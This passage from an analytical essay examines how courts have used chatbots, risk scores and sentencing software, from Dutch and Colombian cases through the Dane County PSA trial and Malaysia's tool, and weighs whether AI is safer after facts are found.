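Judgments are the best record of what these judges did, and they often show what the judge asked, what the chatbot answered and where the judge used the answer in the reasoning. But readers cannot tell from them how common the practice is. Colombia's Constitutional Court noted in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) that such uses had come to light only when judges declared them, so there could be many more. Readers also cannot tell whether the chatbot changed the result, because nobody decided the same case without it.

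### Solar panels in Gelderland

In June 2024, a judge at the Rechtbank Gelderland, a Dutch district court, had to calculate compensation in a dispute between neighbours. One had built a roof extension, and the other claimed it had made his solar panels 77 per cent less profitable. The judge needed to know how long such panels last. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), he estimated "partly on the basis of ChatGPT" that panels from 2009 last between 25 and 30 years, and settled on 27.5.

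Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) report in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that the judge also used ChatGPT for the average price of electricity and for whether damaged insulation material could still be used. As far as they know, no Dutch judge had referred to ChatGPT in a judgment before.

The lifespan and the price are general facts, which a court would normally take from the parties' documents or from an expert. They have nothing to do with what the neighbours did or which of them was honest. In the car case, the equivalent would be asking a chatbot how much an old collision reduces a car's value.

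This kind of help does not fit neatly into the five levels, because ChatGPT supplied information itself, as an expert witness might, rather than working on evidence from the parties. The fourth level is the closest, since the software in effect suggested a finding and the judge adopted it.

Small differences in these figures can matter. Panels from 2009 will stop working in 2034 if they last 25 years, and in 2039 if they last 30. That is about 10 or 15 years after the judgment, so an award for future losses would be about 50% larger with the longer lifespan. An error in the electricity price would change the award by the same percentage.

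DutchReview's *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* reports the court's position that ChatGPT had no major influence on the outcome. That may be true if other material supported the same figures, but the sentence about the panels' lifespan names no other source, so readers cannot check whether any did.

Some Dutch lawyers compared the judge's use of ChatGPT to looking something up on Google, and thought it acceptable as long as the parties could comment. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree. A search engine leads to a page the parties can read and criticise, but ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time, and its answer was not a source anyone could verify. They see little point in inviting comment on such an answer, especially if the parties do not know which version the judge used or what he typed.

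Van Duin and Rietveld also consider chatbots unsuitable "by definition" for investigating facts. This goes too far for chatbots that can search the web and link to what they find. Van Duin and Rietveld rightly reply that the chatbot's output is still not an original source, but a judge can open the linked page and rely on that instead. The chatbot has then only found a document, which is the first level of help. The parties would still need a chance to respond to the document, because it came from outside the case.

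### A blood alcohol reading in Pereira

A Colombian appeal court asked ChatGPT a factual question in a case that ended in a conviction, as Boada Acosta and Márquez (2024) describe in *Un buen ejemplo de cómo no usar ChatGPT*. One night in October 2013, a motorcyclist fatally injured a woman crossing the road between Armenia and Pereira. He was travelling at 43 to 54 kilometres per hour where the limit was 30.

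The trial judge acquitted the defendant of negligent homicide. The victim had got out of a taxi and crossed without looking, and the judge thought that alcohol had slowed her reflexes. In April 2024, the Tribunal Superior de Pereira reversed the acquittal and convicted him. The court had asked ChatGPT how many glasses of wine, rum, beer or aguardiente, a local spirit, corresponded to 20 milligrams of ethanol per 100 millilitres of blood. From the answer, it concluded that the amount was insignificant and would not have affected her.

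The tribunal disclosed the date of its ChatGPT exchange, the questions, the answers and a link, but not which version it used. The defence first saw this material in the judgment that convicted the defendant. Boada Acosta and Márquez argue that this violated his right to contest the evidence. Colombian criminal procedure does not let judges call evidence on their own initiative at trial or rely on private knowledge, and specialised facts should come from an expert whom both sides can question.

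Their objection also applies to sources other than AI. In 2022, Colombia's Supreme Court had upheld a similar complaint in a civil case, after a court used information from the internet about how the length of a skid mark relates to a vehicle's speed. More accurate information would not have resolved the complaint in either case.

They also criticise the answer itself, because the effect of alcohol depends on a person's sex, weight and metabolism, among other things, and the tribunal told ChatGPT none of this. Omar Cárdenas, who has written on AI in civil procedure, later put the same questions to GPT-4 and told it to answer as a forensic expert. This time the answer was that there was not enough information to be precise.

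The tribunal may still have been right about the alcohol. The reading was a quarter of the legal limit for drivers in England. But the tribunal needed to know whether that much alcohol would have slowed this woman's reactions and whether quicker reactions would have saved her, rather than the number of drinks. An expert could have addressed both questions, and the defence could have challenged the answers.

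Boada Acosta and Márquez regard ChatGPT's answer as decisive for the conviction. The tribunal also relied on the motorcyclist's speed and held that a rider who breaks the traffic rules cannot count on others to obey them, but ChatGPT's answer removed one of the two reasons for thinking that the woman had caused the accident herself. As in Gelderland, this use of AI was closest to the fourth level of help, but the result was a criminal conviction rather than an adjusted award.

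### What Colombia's Constitutional Court decided

Four months after the Pereira judgment, the Constitutional Court ruled on a different judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from health-care charges and to make his insurer pay for transport to his therapy. She won, and in January 2023 a labour judge upheld the decision on appeal. His judgment included ChatGPT's answers to four questions, such as whether the charges were a barrier to treatment and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably.

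These were mainly questions of law, so ChatGPT did not weigh any evidence. The court held that the judge had not violated the parties' right to due process, essentially because he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision. In the judgment, he stated his position, identified the legal rules and an earlier case, and resolved the dispute before he introduced the chatbot.

The order of a written judgment is weak evidence of the order in which a judge thought. A judge could read a chatbot's answer before writing the reasons and still put the exchange at the end. The court had also ordered an assistant judge to take a statement from the labour judge, but in its summary it relied on how he had arranged the judgment.

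The court then set limits on how judges may use AI in future cases. They may use it for administration, managing documents, and correcting or summarising texts. They may not use it to replace work that needs human reasoning, including interpreting the facts and the evidence, giving reasons and making the decision. Doing so would violate several guarantees, including due process in the handling of evidence.

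Summarising testimony therefore seems to be allowed, and a judge clearly may not let software make the findings. It is less clear whether the fourth level is allowed. Suppose the judge in the car case decides how much the friend's testimony counts, then asks a chatbot for its assessment and compares the two. The court's wording seems to rule this out, since she would be using AI to interpret evidence. But its reasoning about the labour judge suggests that this is allowed, because she would already have weighed the testimony herself. The court did not have to choose between these readings.

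The Constitutional Court tested ChatGPT by putting the labour judge's questions to it again, more than a year after his exchange. In 2023, the chatbot had answered that the Court had decided similar cases favourably. This time it said that it had no access to case-law databases and that the user should consult them. When the Court added that a Colombian judge was asking, the chatbot answered yes again. A judge can settle that question by looking up the cases, but would have nothing similar to look up if a chatbot gave three different answers about whether the buyer's friend was reliable.

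The court also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. ChatGPT said no, which the court took as a sign that the tool knew its own limits. That answer is much less informative, because a chatbot produces statements about its abilities the same way it produces its other answers, and they can be just as wrong.

The labour judge's decision remained valid, although the court found that he had not been transparent or careful enough. The court did approve of his keeping the child's personal data and medical history out of the chatbot. It also ordered the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to publish guidance on generative AI within four months and to send the ruling to every Colombian court. As part of this, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) produced a short question-and-answer guide to the ruling.

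### A conviction drafted before the trial had ended

A later Colombian case involved the assessment of all the evidence. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a prosecution for sexual offences against a child under 14. Closing arguments were due in 2025, but before the oral stage had finished, the defence found a draft judgment in the digital case file. The draft already assessed the evidence, convicted the accused and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. It also showed signs of AI use.

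Colombia's Supreme Court overturned a decision of the Tribunal Superior de Cali and upheld the accused's rights to due process and an impartial trial. If software wrote the assessment, this was at least the fourth level of help, and it would have become the fifth if the judge had signed the draft without reconsidering the evidence. Signs of AI use are not proof, but the draft was unfair either way, because a judge who had written it by hand would also have decided how much the evidence counted before hearing the closing arguments. AI makes it more tempting to prepare a draft early, since doing so takes only minutes.

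### Summaries in a British tax dispute

Judge Christopher McNall chose a much safer case for his first use of AI in a decision. *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), concerned eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million of tax at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the British tax authority, to hand over more documents. McNall had to rule on that request, not on whether anyone owed the tax, and both sides had agreed that he could do so without a hearing.

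McNall used Copilot Chat, the private tool available to English judges, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. This was the second level of help. He explained that the application suited this approach because he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide on "the honesty or credibility of any party". He wrote that he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself.

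Even so, he had to draw conclusions about facts. He found that HMRC had not searched its records properly, partly because the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. Letters from 2009 and 2011 also seemed inconsistent with what HMRC was reported to be arguing, and he thought it "inherently implausible" that HMRC no longer had copies of its own letters.

These are inferences from documents, like the inference in the car case that the seller knew about the damage because his name was on the invoice. If a summary had left out the eight missing documents, McNall might have had less reason to doubt the search. With no witnesses, he did not have to judge credibility, but he still had to weigh what the papers proved. His protection against a bad summary was to check it, and a mistake would have done limited harm, because an unnecessary search wastes time and money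 but does not decide who owes tax.

McNall ordered HMRC to search again and disclose what it found by 30 October 2025, including documents that hurt its case. He refused the request for HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

McNall volunteered an account of his method, but he did not publish the summaries or say how much time they had saved or whether he had corrected any errors. A sentence each on time and errors would have made the decision more useful to other judges. He may have had little to gain from saying more, given the criticism the judge in Gelderland received for being open.

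### Shanghai's evidence checks

China's courts have built AI into their ordinary work on a much larger scale. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) compare courts in Brazil, China and the United States. They describe Chinese systems that find and analyse similar cases and draft judgments, and regional projects that offer "robojudges". They attribute this partly to the government's ambitions for AI and partly to its wish to strengthen the courts' legitimacy and reach.

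Shanghai's "206" system deals directly with evidence in criminal cases. The city's High People's Court began developing it in 2017 with the technology company iFlytek, and named it after the date the court received the assignment, 6 February. The system makes two kinds of check.

In the first, the software compares each piece of evidence with the requirements for its type, such as the necessary signatures on a record of questioning. In the second, it looks for gaps and contradictions across the whole file, for example if a suspect confesses to using a knife but the medical report describes injuries from a blunt object. It flags the problem and leaves the officials to deal with it.

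Both checks belong to the third level, unless the software also reports that the evidence is strong enough to convict.

Neither check can show that the evidence is true. If the police had pressed an innocent suspect to change his confession until it matched the medical report, the file would contain no contradiction. A list of required evidence could also bring back some features of the old system of legal proofs. A judge might come to treat a complete list as sufficient for a conviction, or an incomplete list as ruling one out.

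Cui Yadong, the court's president while it developed the system, has written a book about it. A developer's account is more useful for learning what software is meant to do than for judging how well it works. To find out whether the checks prevent wrongful convictions, independent researchers would need access to the case files, including those from cases where the software raised no warning and the conviction later proved unsafe.

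In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI for courts nationwide. AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, judges remain responsible for their decisions, and users may decline AI help. Like India's draft regulations, the opinion rules out the fifth level but permits AI to give advice.

The right to decline may protect judges less than it seems to, because the same opinion allows courts to refer to AI output when they supervise judges' work. A judge who disagrees with the software about a confession might therefore expect a manager to ask why, and agreeing with the software would be easier.

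### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a major arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it.

The association developed the software using past awards in construction cases. The software summarizes the claims, and the parties can check whether the summary is accurate. It then evaluates their submissions and evidence and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it and issues the final award.

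Of the uses described here, this comes closest to letting AI weigh all the evidence in a dispute. A contractor might claim payment for extra work, relying on emails and site records, while the owner relies on the contract and photographs of defects. The software would assess what each of these proves before the arbitrator does. This is the fourth level of help if the arbitrator goes back to the emails and photographs. It is close to the fifth if the arbitrator only reads the draft and finds it convincing.

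Limiting the service to documents avoids questions of demeanour, but not all questions of credibility. Two site managers may have written opposite accounts of the same conversation, and somebody still has to decide which to accept. A program trained on past awards can learn how arbitrators explain such a choice, but not which choices were correct, because an award records what the arbitrator believed.

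The parties' consent partly addresses the objection about legitimacy, since nobody has to let software assess their evidence. But consent doesn't make mistakes easier to correct. American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which don't include ordinary factual errors, so the human arbitrator's review is usually the last chance to catch a mistake such as a misread email.

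The association could show how much that review adds by publishing how often arbitrators change a draft's findings, and on which kinds of evidence. A very low figure could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators had stopped checking them closely. To tell the difference, the association could ask some arbitrators to decide a case before seeing the draft and compare the results.

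### Quebec's pilot without evidence

The Superior Court of Québec kept almost all evidence out of its AI pilot, which ran with 22 judges from December 2025 to March 2026. The court could not guarantee that all processing would take place in Canada, so it told the judges not to enter personal or confidential information from ongoing cases. It also configured its nine assistants to refuse to help with decisions, draft judgments or summarize long texts, so the pilot did not officially reach even the first level of help with evidence.

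Six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported using the assistants to summarise texts or documents. These may have been short texts, which the restriction did not cover, but the court acknowledged that a determined user could get around its instructions. Judges also found that the assistants could turn scans of handwritten notes into typed text, a use the court had not planned. If a judge did this with notes of testimony, a misread word could change what the witness appeared to have said.

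Sixteen of the 19 respondents (84 per cent) agreed that AI was compatible with judging, provided a clear governance framework was in place. The other three were neutral, and all of them belonged to a group of six whose access the court had withdrawn before the pilot ended. This suggests that the answers partly reflected how satisfied the judges were with the pilot.

The pilot revealed a practical problem that would matter more if a court used AI on evidence. Shortly before the launch, the language model behind Microsoft's Copilot changed to the next version. The assistants behaved differently enough that the court had to test them all again, which delayed the start by several weeks. Even if a court had carefully tested an evidence tool on old cases, the supplier could replace the model before the next trial or in the middle of one.

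The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work. As a result, it could report what the judges thought of the assistants, but not whether those judges worked better than colleagues without them. This gap is common, and the Nuffield Foundation's 2026 review of AI in the UK justice system found that deployment is outpacing independent evidence. The gap mattered little in Quebec, because a judge can see at once whether a rewritten sentence is better. A judge cannot check advice about a witness that way, so a court testing such advice could not rely on a satisfaction survey.

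## Help after the facts are found: the argument and the record in sentencing and bail

A court that keeps AI away from the evidence can still use it for later steps, such as applying the law or choosing a sentence. Some judges think AI is safer there. US courts used statistical scores in bail and sentencing long before chatbots existed, so researchers have had time to study the effects.

### The case for helping later

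Suppose the judge in the car case has found that the seller made the promise and knew it was false. To decide what the buyer can claim, she turns to statutes and earlier judgments, and software can help her find them. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, JudgeGPT, the assistant tested in Pakistan, searches 129,235 documents, nearly all of them court rulings. It picks the ten most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. A judge can open a cited ruling and check whether it supports the answer, but she cannot check advice about a witness this way.

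Courts should also treat like cases alike. If a criminal court convicted the seller of fraud, his sentence should resemble those for similar frauds. Software can compare hundreds of past sentences, more than any judge can remember. In countries with sentencing guidelines, anyone can check the software's recommendation against the published range.

There is evidence that judges need help with consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Small sets of rules based on facts such as age and earlier warrants could predict most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. In matched similar cases, a magistrate repeated their earlier result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time.

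The second figure probably overstates how often magistrates disagree in everyday cases. Across the whole dataset, magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5 per cent of cases. Two magistrates who refused it at random at that rate would agree about 71 per cent of the time, so the matched cases were probably not typical. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent still suggests that the result depends partly on which magistrate is sitting.

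Supporters also point out that appeal courts correct mistakes of law but seldom disturb findings of fact. They conclude that a court should save human time on the later steps and spend it on the witnesses. The UK judge who would welcome AI help setting out the facts on appeal, where another judge has already found them, made a similar point.

Appeals correct errors of law more reliably than errors in the length of a sentence. The English Court of Appeal generally reduces a sentence only if it is wrong in principle or manifestly excessive, and American federal appeal courts also defer to the sentencing judge. If software recommended a sentence two months too long and the judge imposed it, an appeal court would probably let it stand.

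### Dividing the work or sharing it

Some legal scholars want judges and software to do separate tasks. Software could transcribe the hearing, put the judgment into the court's template and remove names before publication. Once the court had tested it, the software would do the whole of each task, and the judge would do everything else.

These scholars object to having software and a judge work on the same task, with the judge checking the software's output. People tend to assume that a machine approaches a problem as they do, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. Automation bias and the loss of unpractised skills weaken the checking further. Eventually the judge may approve whatever the software suggests. The court has then handed over the decision without admitting it, perhaps to a tool that nobody would have trusted to decide alone.

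The argument supports keeping AI out of the weighing of evidence, but not moving it to sentencing. A recommended sentence is a clear example of shared work, because the judge must consider the same question the software has just answered. On this view, a court should decide openly whether a judge or software performs such a task, even if that means banning AI from it. Paar (2026), who shares the view that AI differs in kind from human intelligence, also warns against continually improving it in the hope that it will become good enough.

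The warning that judges will approve everything an AI recommends is partly a factual claim, and the bail and sentencing record discussed below gives it little support so far. Dividing the work between judges and AI also requires tasks that can be separated, and fact-finding is hard to separate from the decisions that follow it.

### Why the facts do not stay settled

Which facts matter depends on the law. If the buyer claims damages for fraud, the judge must decide whether the seller knew about the crash or did not care whether his promise was true. If she has found only that he made a false promise, she has to go back to the invoice. Software that went straight to a remedy might rely on an unstated assumption that he knew.

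A well-designed program could avoid this by stopping to report that the law requires a finding on what the seller knew. JusticeAxis, the system described earlier, has a similar safeguard. The objection therefore applies to software that fills gaps by itself, but much less to software that identifies them. The judge would still have to be ready to return to the evidence after the software had started work.

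Judges also find facts when sentencing. Suppose the seller pleads guilty to fraud but says he made the promise on the spur of the moment, while the prosecution says he had planned the deception for weeks. His plea does not settle this, and the answer could determine whether he goes to prison. In England, the judge can hold a Newton hearing, named after a 1982 case, and hear evidence without a jury. She must be sure of the prosecution's version before she sentences him on it. Federal judges in the United States usually need to find only that such facts are more likely than not.

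The judge may also have to decide whether the seller is sorry, what part he played if others were involved, and whether he is likely to do it again. Some of this is in official records, and software can count previous convictions, but remorse is harder to assess. *Man and machine*, the review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, gives remorse as an example of something a judge may consider but a risk score leaves out. This is not clearly an advantage for the judge, since research on demeanour gives little reason to think that people can tell real remorse from a good performance. But she can check evidence such as an apology the seller made before his arrest or money he has already repaid.

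Another objection is that many judges think punishment is as much a matter for human judgement as fact-finding is. The UK participants were divided on using AI to choose sentences. In Dworkin's terms, sentencing is closer to strong discretion than fact-finding is, because a judge choosing between 10 and 12 months may have no standard that makes either correct. If AI should be kept out of fact-finding to protect judicial discretion, the same reason applies at least as strongly to sentencing.

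Supporters of AI can reply that legislatures already narrow this discretion with guidelines and maximum sentences, and that an AI recommendation leaves the final choice to the judge. Whether judges really keep that choice depends on how they respond to recommendations, which researchers have studied.

### How a tool turns a record into a score

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Its designers use past cases with known outcomes to measure how strongly facts such as age and previous convictions were associated with the outcome, and then assign points to each fact.

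Suppose that in past cases a pending charge multiplied the odds of missing court by 1.3, and an earlier missed court date multiplied them by 2.2. A designer could round these to one point and two points, so a person with both would score three. Combining the odds correctly would mean multiplying, but adding whole points is easier for a clerk to do by hand. The designer then converts the totals to a scale, perhaps from one to six.

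The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use for bail, is based on nine factors from a person's criminal history, together with age, and does not use race or gender. It gives one score from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate set of rules combines these results with other information, such as the county's resources and how much risk it will tolerate, to recommend release or cash bail.

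The recommendation therefore includes a policy choice as well as a prediction. A tool may correctly estimate that a person has a 35 per cent chance of missing court, but statistics cannot determine whether that risk is high enough to justify cash bail.

The predictions are better than guessing but far from certain. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review in which pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. In another review, studies of more than 500 people found values between 0.57 and 0.75 for sentencing tools. Most studies measure new arrests or convictions, which miss undetected crimes and depend partly on where the police are active.

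A score also depends on accurate records. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of bail decisions that none of their best simple models could predict. Every one involved an error in the data or on a form, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset lacked. A judge who relied on a score calculated from the same data would have been relying on the same errors and gaps.

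### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the use of risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

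Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that COMPAS used data about groups to judge him as an individual, and that it took gender into account. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had given other reasons for it and would have imposed the same one without the scores.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. It also required reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.

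These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether Loomis can be supervised safely in the community, but if she decides that he cannot, she will probably send him to prison. It is hard to see how she could use the score to decide on supervision without letting it influence whether he is imprisoned.

The case also shows that facts can remain in dispute after a guilty plea. Prosecutors dropped the charges over the shooting in the plea agreement, but Wisconsin law let the judge consider them at sentencing. COMPAS could not help determine whether Loomis had taken part in the shooting. India's draft rules, which ban risk scoring, would have kept the scores out.

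### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on how a score affects judges also comes from Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judicial decisions. In Dane County, staff calculated PSA risk scores for everyone who came to a first hearing after arrest. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Otherwise the judge decided without the printout.

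The judge could release the person on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis covers 1,891 people from the first 12 months. The percentages below come from the published counts.

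| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Later missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Later committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Later committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge released 705 people on signature bonds in each group, so the PSA made almost no difference to how many people had to pay, but it had some effect on who did. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 per cent after seeing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the advice followed it 70 per cent of the time, but the counts show 75.5 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is how often the judge agreed with the advice without seeing it.

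The judge's decisions therefore moved slightly towards the tool's advice. To find out whether the decisions improved, researchers need to count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. They can't observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what a person who had to pay bail would have done on a signature bond.

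Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solved part of this problem using the random assignment, which should give each group about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, she must be requiring bail from fewer of them there. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

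For example, 22.4 per cent of cases without the PSA ended with a signature bond and a new crime, compared with 21.3 per cent of cases with it, a fall of 1.1 points. Signature bonds with no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent of cases, which implies 0.7 points fewer unnecessary bail decisions. The combined improvement is about 1.7 points, but with groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method on slightly updated data and also found no significant improvement.

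They then estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have required cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for the judge, and would have made more people pay unnecessarily. A large language model deciding alone also performed worse than the judge. The tool's severity may come partly from the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations, so the tool might have done better with a different threshold.

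These interim results come from one county and one tool, and they do not rule out a small benefit. Imai and colleagues also found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but they called these findings suggestive because only about a fifth of the people in the trial were women.

### Studies outside Wisconsin

The rest of the research has found similar results. *Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. One analysis combined 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced such tools. It describes the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

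Simulations suggest larger gains are possible. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on past bail cases and compared its choices with those of real judges. They estimated that following the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and often released them. But the program was more advanced than the tools most courts use, and the simulation assumed that everyone would follow it.

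Judges often do not follow a tool's advice. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges frequently departed from its advice and that its influence declined over time. People worried about automation bias would expect the opposite. The departures may still have done harm, since Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, which may reflect racial bias among the judges.

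Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with addresses in another state, although an out-of-state address was a poor predictor of misconduct. A court that relies on human review therefore needs to know which judges improve on the algorithm's advice, as well as how often judges reject it.

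These results come from simple scores, mostly in the United States. A chatbot can give a judge several persuasive paragraphs arguing that a defendant should go to prison, which she may find harder to dismiss than a number from one to six. Judges' resistance to scores is therefore weak evidence that they would resist well-written advice.

### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysia went beyond risk scores and introduced software that recommends sentences. A court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it on 19 February 2020. *Sabah court passed four sentences with AI assistance* reports that the software based its recommendations on court records from 2014 to 2019 and at first covered only drug possession and rape. The Star's *Coded justice* (2020) reports that a lawyer immediately challenged the software as unconstitutional.

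The judiciary announced in July 2021 that it would extend the software in stages to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia. According to the University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), the judge enters facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the amount of any drugs. The software recommends a sentencing range based on similar cases in Sabah and Sarawak. Chandran (2022) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that lawyers objected to the narrow data and the loss of judicial discretion.

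The objection to the data is serious because, if courts in Sabah had punished foreign workers more severely than citizens for the same offence, a program that matched new cases to old ones by nationality could recommend doing so again. That would be consistent with treating like cases alike only if nationality were a good reason for a harsher sentence.

As of July 2026, the University of Oxford lists the tool as nationwide in scope and describes three reported cases:

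- In 2020, a man had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The software suggested 10 months in prison, and the magistrate imposed 12 to deter others. The High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why.
- In 2021, the software suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for causing hurt, and the court imposed 1,800.
- In 2025, the High Court upheld a sentence of 10 months for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, the same length as the software had recommended.

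Malaysian judges have evidently felt free to depart from the advice, and in both examples they imposed a harsher sentence. The software may have been inconsistent in the two drug cases, since it recommended 10 months for both men although one had seven times as much of the drug. There may be a good explanation, such as a difference in their criminal records, but the published accounts do not give one. Three reported cases are far too few to show how often judges simply accept the recommendation.

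Malaysia's government calls the tool a non-binding guideline. The country has no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory AI training for judges, although the government is preparing a general law on AI. The European Union's AI Act requires courts to assign overseers to high-risk systems, and *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines what happens if courts assign the judges who use those systems.

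### Sentences close to the average

Researchers have more recently studied whether a language model could recommend criminal sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was.

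Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treat the judges' average as a cautious substitute. A model can be closer to this average than the judges are without being closer to every plausible correct answer, although Perry and colleagues argue otherwise.

Suppose five judges would give an offender 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always says 9 years differs from it by only 1 year. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model does worse than the typical judge, because it is wrong by 5 years and the judges are wrong by 4 on average.

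If most judges were too harsh for the same reason, their average would be too harsh, and a model trained on similar judgments might be too. The comparison of variation also favours the models, since 123 people with different careers will differ more than repeated answers from a few programs. A fairer test would also have the same judge sentence the same case several times.

Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances still should not receive very different sentences because they appeared before different judges. A model could help a judge notice that her proposed sentence is unusual. She could then look for a reason, but she should remember that it may be something the model was never given.

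The experiment does not show that a model can handle a whole sentencing hearing. The researchers supplied the facts, so neither the judges nor the models had to decide whether an offender had planned the attack or whether an apology was sincere.

### Whether the later stage is safer

AI is safer to use for some tasks that come after the facts are found. When the facts are agreed and the question is whether a precedent applies, a judge can check the AI's answer by reading the precedent, and an appeal court can correct her if she gets it wrong. Researchers can test a bail tool, as they did in Dane County, because courts eventually learn whether the people they released came back, but courts seldom learn whether they believed the right witness.

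Choosing a sentence has neither advantage. A guideline may give a range, but nothing that happens afterwards shows that 10 months was right and 12 was wrong. A person who later stays out of trouble may still have received a longer sentence than he deserved. The stakes are also high, since a mistake can keep someone in prison for months.

The record shows neither serious harm nor much benefit from risk tools, partly because judges often ignored them. This gives little reassurance to a court planning to introduce a more persuasive system, which would do more harm if its advice were wrong, as well as more good if it were right. There is also no comparable trial of AI advice on witnesses, so there is no experimental basis for saying that AI advice is safer in sentencing.
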